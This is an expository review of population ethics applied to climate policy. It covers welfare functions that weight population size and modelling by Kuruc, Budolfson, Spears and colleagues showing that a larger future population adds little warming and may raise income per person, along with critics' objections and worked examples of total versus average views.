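Researchers need not choose a single view before analysing a policy. Kuruc and colleagues recommend a general welfare function, which Arrhenius and colleagues also use. In slightly changed notation, it is

W = G(N) × [H(average of F(u)) − H(F(c))]

where N is the number of people, u is each person's lifetime well-being and c is the critical level. G sets the weight on numbers. If G(N) equals N, the result is the total view or a critical-level view, and if G is constant, it is the average view. A G that rises ever more slowly gives a view in between, on which each extra life adds less than the one before. F and H control inequality aversion. Leaving both out gives simple utilitarian sums or averages, while a curved F gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Views that rank people from worst off to best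 off do not fit the formula, and neither do views that consider only effects on particular people.

A convenient choice is G(N) = N^β, with β between 0 (average) and 1 (total). In the earlier example of four people at 10 and a newcomer at 6, with a critical level of zero, adding the newcomer makes the world worse if β is below about 0.37 and better if it is above. A researcher can report such a threshold for a real policy to show which ethical positions support it.

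### Two arguments about climate policy

John Broome and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had raised the worry that nobody can know the right climate policy without first settling population ethics. In the 2021 chapter, Arrhenius and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this.

The first is that the rival views may share a best option. If decarbonising as fast as politics allows is best on both the total and the average view, the choice of policy is the same, even if 90 percent of the cut is almost as good on one view and much worse on the other. Economists call this a corner solution, because the best choice lies at the edge of what is possible. The authors also describe a programme of education for young women that improves lives, slows warming and leads women to have fewer children. They suppose that the reduced climate threat adds more good lives in the long run than the lower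 birth rate removes, which makes the programme better on every view they consider. This result depends largely on that supposition. The 2017 DICE runs included no such gain in later lives, and in those runs the smaller population was much worse on the total view.

Their other argument is that the impossibility theorems assume populations can be of any size, while real policies cannot produce unlimited populations. One could therefore use the total view up to some enormous limit, such as 10^58 people, and let the value of additional people level off beyond it. This ranks every realistic policy as the total view does, but does not imply the repugnant conclusion in its original, unlimited form. Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge that if an excellent life is a hundred times as good as a barely good one, 10^58 barely good lives still outrank any number of excellent lives below 10^56. The limit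 will not reassure anyone who objects to that kind of trade, and the argument does not help someone drawn to the average view.

The review summarises a parallel case that Kuruc and McFadden made for farmed animals in 2021. If factory-farmed animals have lives that are bad on balance, having slightly fewer of them raises both total and average well-being across species. If their lives are instead slightly good but below the average, having fewer would raise the average and lower the total, so the views would disagree. The views may disagree more often about wild animals, because a change in their environment may mainly affect their number and have little effect on their average well-being.

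### Direction and amount

The case for agreement is strongest on the direction of climate policy, for which Kuruc and colleagues cite the 2017 study. But that study used the per-period average view, which they reject in the review, and in its model emissions did not affect population. It therefore cannot show whether the total and timeless average views would agree if climate policy changed the number of births.

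The views can also agree that emissions should fall without agreeing on how much. Budolfson and Spears accept that the views may differ on how fast to decarbonise and which industries to put first, but they expect this to matter little if politics allows less than either view recommends. A government assessing a single regulation, however, needs a specific number for the social cost of carbon. A rule that costs $60 for each tonne of emissions it avoids passes a cost-benefit test at a social cost of $80 per tonne and fails at $40, although both values justify some cuts.

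The shrinking-population model has the same limitation. With 1 percent growth, slowing the decline doubles the total but raises the average by only 50 percent. If the policy that slowed the decline also reduced everyone's well-being by 40 percent, the total would still rise from 100 to 120, but the average would fall from 2 to 1.8. Slower decline is better by both measures, but this policy would be worthwhile only by the total.

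Disagreement about the price matters most where climate change could end humanity early. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, built an integrated assessment model in which climate policy changes the probability of extinction. In an earlier version, *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, they report that this risk affects the choice of policy more than ordinary climate damage does. In their model, higher inequality aversion reduces the welfare loss when the present generation consumes less, but it also reduces the welfare gain from preventing extinction. The most ambitious policy usually comes out best when inequality aversion is low and the welfare function gives more weight to the number of people. Kuruc and colleagues describe this as slightly less agreement than in other studies.

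## 2023 to 2026: how much population size matters for warming and living standards

Whether a larger future population would be good depends partly on how the extra people would affect everyone else, and climate damage is the harm most often expected of them. Kuruc has been estimating that damage since 2023 with Budolfson, Spears and the economists Michael Geruso and Sangita Vyas. In the December 2025 revision of their working paper *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025), they compare a world whose population shrinks after this century's peak with one whose population levels off at about 13.5 billion. They find that the larger population makes the world less than a tenth of a degree warmer by 2200 and eventually raises income per person.

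### Why extra people add few emissions

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that long-run warming depends roughly on the sum of all emissions, past and future. Let E0 be current annual emissions, g the growth rate of the population and d the rate at which emissions per person fall. Annual emissions in year t are then E0 × e^(−(d − g)×t), and adding up all future years gives

Long-run emissions = past emissions + E0 / (d − g)

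The formula requires d to be larger than g, since otherwise emissions never die away. Past emissions come to roughly 50 times E0.

In the authors' example, emissions per person fall by 1.8 percent a year and the population shrinks by 0.2 percent a year, from 8 billion today to about 5.5 billion in 2200. Total emissions therefore fall by about 2 percent a year, and future emissions add up to E0/0.02, or 50 years' worth at the current rate. If the population immediately stopped shrinking, future emissions would be E0/0.018. That adds 5.6 years' worth of current emissions, or 5 by the linear approximation the authors use, and raises the total of past and future emissions by only 5 or 6 percent. Estimates the authors cite imply that a payment at birth worth a tenth of a household's annual income could achieve at most about a third of the change in births needed to stop the decline.

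The effect is small because populations change slowly. The higher growth rate takes about 50 years to make the population 10 percent larger, and by then emissions per person have fallen to about 40 percent of today's level. The authors accept that the argument would have failed half a century ago, before emissions per person had begun to fall.

It also weakens if decarbonisation is slow. For a world where total emissions fall by 1 percent a year instead of 2, the authors put the increase in long-run emissions at 10 percent, but their formula gives 13 percent by the linear approximation and 17 percent exactly.

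### Two population paths in a modified DICE

To estimate temperatures and incomes, Budolfson and colleagues use the 2016 version of DICE with three changes. In the standard model, productivity grows at a preset rate. Here it depends on the number of workers, following growth theory in which people produce ideas and everyone can use the same idea at once. If A is productivity and L is the labour force,

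Growth rate of A = α × L / A^3.1

Dividing by a power of A makes new ideas harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In the long run, a 1 percent larger workforce raises productivity by about 0.3 percent. The authors choose α so that the model reproduces DICE's productivity path when given DICE's population.

DICE treats everyone as a worker, but in the modified version children and retired people consume without producing. The modified version also makes emissions from land use, such as deforestation, rise in proportion to population. Emissions per unit of output follow the same path whatever the population, so the model leaves out any cleaner technology that a larger population might invent.

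The Depopulation path follows the UN's 2022 medium projection until 2100, after which fertility converges to 1.66 births per woman, the US rate in 2021. On the Stabilization path, every country with fertility below the replacement rate (2.04 in this model) jumps to that rate immediately and stays there. Countries above it follow the UN's projected decline until they reach it. Kuruc and his coauthors know this jump will not happen and intend it as an upper bound. Even so, the Stabilization population is only 10 percent larger around 2080 and 17 percent larger in 2100. By 2200 it is 90 percent larger, a difference of just over 6 billion people.

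The authors take the pace of mitigation from an outside projection of current policies and calculate temperatures and incomes under each population path. Unlike the 2017 study, this one does not search for the best carbon price, so its results do not depend on any view about the value of lives.

### Warming and income per person

Under current policies, warming in 2200 is 4.17°C on the Depopulation path and 4.25°C on the Stabilization path. Under DICE's damage function, the extra 0.08°C raises annual damage by less than 4 percent. If warming reduces output by a tenth, the extra damage is 0.4 percent of output. But productivity is about 3 percent higher on the Stabilization path in 2100 and more than 10 percent higher in 2200.

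These gains come late. For several decades, income per person is lower on the Stabilization path because the additional children consume without working. This reverses as they grow up, and the working-age share of the population ends up about 2.5 percentage points higher.

In a pessimistic case with much slower decarbonisation, warming in 2200 is 5.89°C with Depopulation and 6.36°C with Stabilization. The authors call this difference small too, but the extra 0.47°C would raise annual damage by about 17 percent if damage grows with the square of temperature. If warming already cost a fifth of output, the additional loss would be a little over 3 percent of output, which is still less than the productivity gain. However, nobody has good evidence on damage at 6°C.

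The estimates have changed as the authors revised the population paths and the model. The table compares the 2025 revision with two drafts from 2023, *A Quantitative Assessment of the Climate Benefits and Economic Costs* (Kuruc, Vyas and colleagues) and *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues). In each pair of temperatures, the Depopulation figure comes first.

| Version | Extra people in 2200 | Current policies | Gap | Pessimistic case | Gap |
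|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 59% | 4.20°C, 4.26°C | 0.06°C | 6.04°C, 6.38°C | 0.34°C |
| December 2023 | 87% | 4.17°C, 4.22°C | 0.05°C | 5.90°C, 6.26°C | 0.36°C |
| December 2025 | 90% | 4.17°C, 4.25°C | 0.08°C | 5.89°C, 6.36°C | 0.47°C |

Budolfson and colleagues ran 192 variants of the model, combining three climate policies, two climate modules, four damage functions and three economic assumptions with two settings each. One damage function cuts economic growth by a full percentage point a year for each degree of warming. In another variant, ideas are so hard to find that productivity only doubles by 2200, instead of growing nearly sixfold. In all 192 variants, long-run income per person was higher with the larger population. With rapid decarbonisation, the temperature difference between the larger and smaller populations was zero to three decimal places.

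However, all 192 variants assume that a larger population or economy produces more ideas. They differ only in how strong this effect is, so they are not independent tests. The temperature result depends only on slow demographic change and falling emissions per person. The income result also depends on this theory of growth holding when populations shrink, and the world's population has not shrunk in modern times.

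A separate eleven-region version addresses the objection that the extra births would mostly occur in countries with high emissions. China's population in 2100 would be more than twice as large with Stabilization as with Depopulation, while sub-Saharan Africa's would be almost the same in both. Warming in 2200 is 4.29°C instead of 4.25°C.

None of this gives an estimate of the social cost of carbon. A damage function that assumes more harm per tonne raises that cost but barely changes the comparison between the two paths, because their emissions differ so little. The result is compatible with the 2017 finding that a higher population projection raises the carbon price on the total view, because for the first several decades that rise came mainly from the larger number of people harmed rather than from their emissions.

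### If the world can remove carbon

In the main runs, net emissions cannot fall below zero. If later generations remove carbon from the air on a large scale, a larger population could end up with a cooler planet. For example, a larger population might have emitted 300 billion tonnes more than a smaller one by the time net emissions turn negative, and then remove 5 billion tonnes more each year. After 60 years, the two populations' cumulative net emissions would be equal, and from then on the larger population's would be lower.

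Those are round numbers, but the authors' simulation also gives about 60 years. Following DICE, they let net emissions turn negative in 2150, and apply the same carbon price to both populations. The Stabilization world has a larger economy, so it removes more carbon. Temperatures on the two paths meet around 2210, and afterwards the larger population has the cooler climate.

This result depends on assuming the same carbon price in both worlds. A smaller population could remove just as much carbon by paying more per tonne, at a higher cost per person. The authors acknowledge that policy would probably differ between the two worlds and that the timing is uncertain.

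### The case that population matters more for emissions

Budolfson and Spears had made a weaker claim in 2021, that lower fertility could not be a core part of climate policy. They found that, with no climate policy, a large fall in fertility reduced projected eventual warming from 7.1°C to 6.4°C. That 0.7°C difference meant lower fertility could still help, and several economists think it would.

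The best-known estimate comes from Casey and Galor's *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?* (2017). Using data on about 150 countries from 1950 to 2010, they found that 1 percent more people raised a country's emissions by about 1.4 percent, while 1 percent more income per person raised them by only 0.2 percent. When they applied these figures to a model of Nigeria, moving from the UN's medium fertility projection to its low one cut annual emissions by 35 percent in 2100 and raised income per person by 15 percent.

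Budolfson and colleagues reply that a 35 percent cut in annual emissions in 2100 is a poor guide to warming, which depends on cumulative emissions. The figure is also for Nigeria alone, which they do not mention. Casey and Galor's regressions imply that emissions rise more than proportionally with population, whereas the modified DICE model ties industrial emissions to output or, in half of its 192 variants, to population one for one. The larger response would probably not change the conclusion, since multiplying the 0.08°C gap by 1.4 gives only about 0.11°C.

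The two studies disagree more sharply about income, but they examine different changes in fertility. Nigeria has high fertility, and Casey and Galor's model includes the extra schooling, capital and land per person that come with smaller families. The Stabilization path doesn't change fertility in such countries until it falls to replacement, and raises births only where fertility is already low. Lower fertility could therefore make Nigerians richer while a lasting decline in world population made people poorer. Casey and Galor think population policy is very unlikely to be the main source of emission cuts.

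Gerlagh, Lupi and Galeotti (2023), in *Fertility and climate change*, start from the fact that population growth accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in emissions since 1970. In their model, parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on their education, without considering the climate damage that each child will cause. The paper estimates this damage at about €22,000 per child born in 2020 if governments price carbon optimally, and at €88,000 if they can influence only fertility. A carbon tax on its own makes people poorer, which in this model leads them to have more children.

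Budolfson and colleagues object that Gerlagh's scenarios for 2060 range from 8 to 12 billion people, while the UN's 95 percent interval is 9.7 to 10.7 billion. Their objection is a good reason to distrust large effects on warming this century, but it does not refute the cost per child, which can be substantial even if few extra births come early enough to change the temperature. The two teams also disagree less than they appear to. When governments price carbon, the best policy in Gerlagh and colleagues' model lowers fertility only from 2.4 to 2.3 children per family. Lowering it to 1.7 is optimal only when carbon pricing is impossible.

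Peter Kruse-Andersen considers whether the extra research done by a larger population could offset its extra emissions. *Directed Technical Change, Environmental Sustainability, and Population Growth* (Kruse-Andersen, 2019) presents a growth model in which researchers can work on both polluting and clean technologies. In a post on an LSE blog, he concludes that a larger research workforce cannot fully offset the emissions from greater production, because each advance takes more research than the last. Budolfson and colleagues do not dispute the direction of this effect, but they object to its size in his 2023 article, where the high-population scenario has more than 9 billion people of working age in 2100. The top of the UN's range is about 7.3 billion, even counting everyone aged 15 and over.

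### Low fertility and prosperity

Other critics doubt that a shrinking population must be poorer. In 2021 Guillaume Marois, Stuart Gietel-Basten and Wolfgang Lutz argued that low fertility may not hinder China's prosperity, using a dependency ratio that weights workers by their productivity. On this measure, a small, well-educated workforce can support more dependants than a head count suggests. Kuruc and colleagues tried it in the May 2023 draft and still found that Stabilization raised living standards. In the 2025 revision they acknowledge omitting a related effect, that a smaller generation can cost less to educate well. The Overpopulation Project's *Two prominent economists talk up population decline* reports the view of Adair Turner, a former chair of the UK's Financial Services Authority, that fertility between 1.5 and 2 is probably better for human welfare than fertility above replacement,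 and that productivity has so far grown faster than the working-age share has shrunk.

The evidence Turner cites comes from countries that could use ideas from a world population that was still growing. It does not show what happens when the world's population shrinks, which is the case Kuruc and his co-authors model. Their own evidence has a similar weakness, because it mostly comes from growing populations.

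### Natural resources and fixed costs

*The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc 2026), a chapter for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, extends the argument beyond emissions. Kuruc first uses US figures to show how slowly a fall in births reduces the population. About 75 percent of the people who will live in the United States in 2050 have already been born, so a 10 percent fall in births would make the 2050 population only 2.5 percent smaller. Most of that reduction would be in the number of children, who emit less than working adults.

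Kuruc puts the temperature gap at up to a third of a degree in the worst emissions scenarios. That figure matches the 2023 drafts and is still in the April 2026 version of the chapter, but the December 2025 revision has 0.47°C, so "almost half a degree" would be more accurate.

The chapter also considers whether fewer people would be richer because each would have more land, minerals and other natural resources. Kuruc and the economist Maya Eden measure the importance of these resources by the share of income that goes to their owners. This share would be large if farmland were so scarce that people were close to starving, because they would spend most of their income on food and much of that money would go to landowners. The actual share has been between 2.5 and 7.5 percent of world income over the past 50 years, and is less than 1 percent in the United States today. On this basis, 1 percent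 fewer people would raise income per person by about 0.05 percent. The long-run productivity loss in *Is Less Really More?* is about six times as large.

Kuruc applies this estimate to populations near or below today's size and warns against using it to argue for a much larger one, so it cannot show that 13.5 billion people would have enough resources. The estimate also relies on prices, so it leaves out things on which nobody collects rent, such as a stable climate, most ocean fish and the survival of a species.

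Kuruc argues that protecting unowned resources depends on rules, not on the number of users. Tiny bands of early humans probably hunted large mammals to extinction, while some large modern populations have cleaned up their air and water. He concedes that a limit on fishing is easier to accept when fewer people share the catch. But he suspects that an ageing electorate would care less about the distant future, though he calls this reasoning speculative.

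A smaller population would also have fewer people to share fixed costs. Building a sea wall or removing a given amount of carbon from the air costs the same whether the population is 100 million or a billion. Some adaptation, such as cooling homes or relocating households, does cost more when there are more households.

### Carrying capacity and other species

Some ecologists reject the assumption that today's population is a safe starting point. Corey Bradshaw and co-authors argued in 2026 that humanity has exceeded the Earth's sustainable carrying capacity, the number of people it can support without running down its resources. They defend the claim against P. J. Haubrock in *Reply to comment on 'Global human population'* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026).

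Their main evidence is a reversal in the early 1960s. Until then, the population's growth rate had risen as the population grew, and since then it has fallen almost in a straight line. Haubrock attributes the fall to the demographic transition, in which death rates and birth rates both decline as societies develop. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that this theory describes the decline without explaining it, and point out that fertility in the Indian state of Kerala fell to about 1.8 children per woman by 1991 although incomes were modest. But they attribute Kerala's decline to education, health services and the empowerment of women, which shows that fertility can fall for reasons other than scarcity. The falling growth rate alone therefore does not establish that scarcity is the cause.

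Their separate estimate, based on ecological footprints, does not depend on that dispute. In that estimate, the population is 3.4 times the sustainable size if humans should use no more than half of what the Earth regenerates, and 2.4 times if they may use 70 percent. They accept that any such target involves value judgments about consumption, fairness and risk.

The timing argument is only a partial answer to this. Bradshaw co-wrote a 2014 paper, which Kuruc cites, arguing that reducing the population is no quick fix for environmental problems. Over two centuries, however, 6 billion more people could make a large difference to wildlife. Emissions per person can fall to zero, after which population no longer affects warming, but people will always need some land and food. Nater (2025), in *Re*, a letter from the campaign group Population Connection, makes a similar point against Geruso and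 Spears. Regulators could fix smog and acid rain by replacing the pollutants, but no such simple substitution would stop biodiversity loss or resource depletion.

Budolfson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out biodiversity, non-human animals, and air and water pollution other than carbon. Leaving out animals could matter, given Kuruc's own work on farming. On present diets, a population 90 percent larger would raise far more animals. If those animals' lives are bad on balance, that harm could outweigh a modest gain in human income.

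### What the results mean for population ethics

The authors make no claim about which population path is better. They report income per person year by year, without adding up the years, and assign no value to the existence of the additional people. They note that this leaves out "potentially one of the major social welfare benefits" of higher fertility.

Choosing between the paths therefore requires an ethical rule as well as the model's results. As an illustration, suppose there are only two generations. The present generation has 8 billion people with a well-being of 10, which Stabilization lowers to 9.8. The later generation has 7 billion people under Depopulation and 13 billion under Stabilization, and each person in it is 5 percent better off under Stabilization. The table shows the outcome for a prosperous and a poor future, with totals in billions.

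| Later well-being with Depopulation | Total, Depopulation | Total, Stabilization | Average, Depopulation | Average, Stabilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 185 | 283 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 136 | 188 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

On the total view, Stabilization is better in both futures. Nearly all of the gain comes from the extra lives, so the size of the income effect hardly matters as long as those lives are good. On the average view, Stabilization is better only in the prosperous future. In the poor future it lowers the average because more people live in the worse period, even though everyone in the later generation is better off than with Depopulation. If past people's lives were much worse than ours, including them in the average would favour Stabilization in both futures.

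A planner who takes the per-period average view ignores the number of people in each generation and has to weigh the early losses directly against the later gains. The discount rate can then determine which population path the planner prefers. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5 percent, a 10 percent rise in income in 2200 counts for about as much as a 0.7 percent rise today, if equal percentage changes matter equally to rich and poor. A planner who discounts at that rate could accept every figure in *Is Less Really More?* and still prefer Depopulation.
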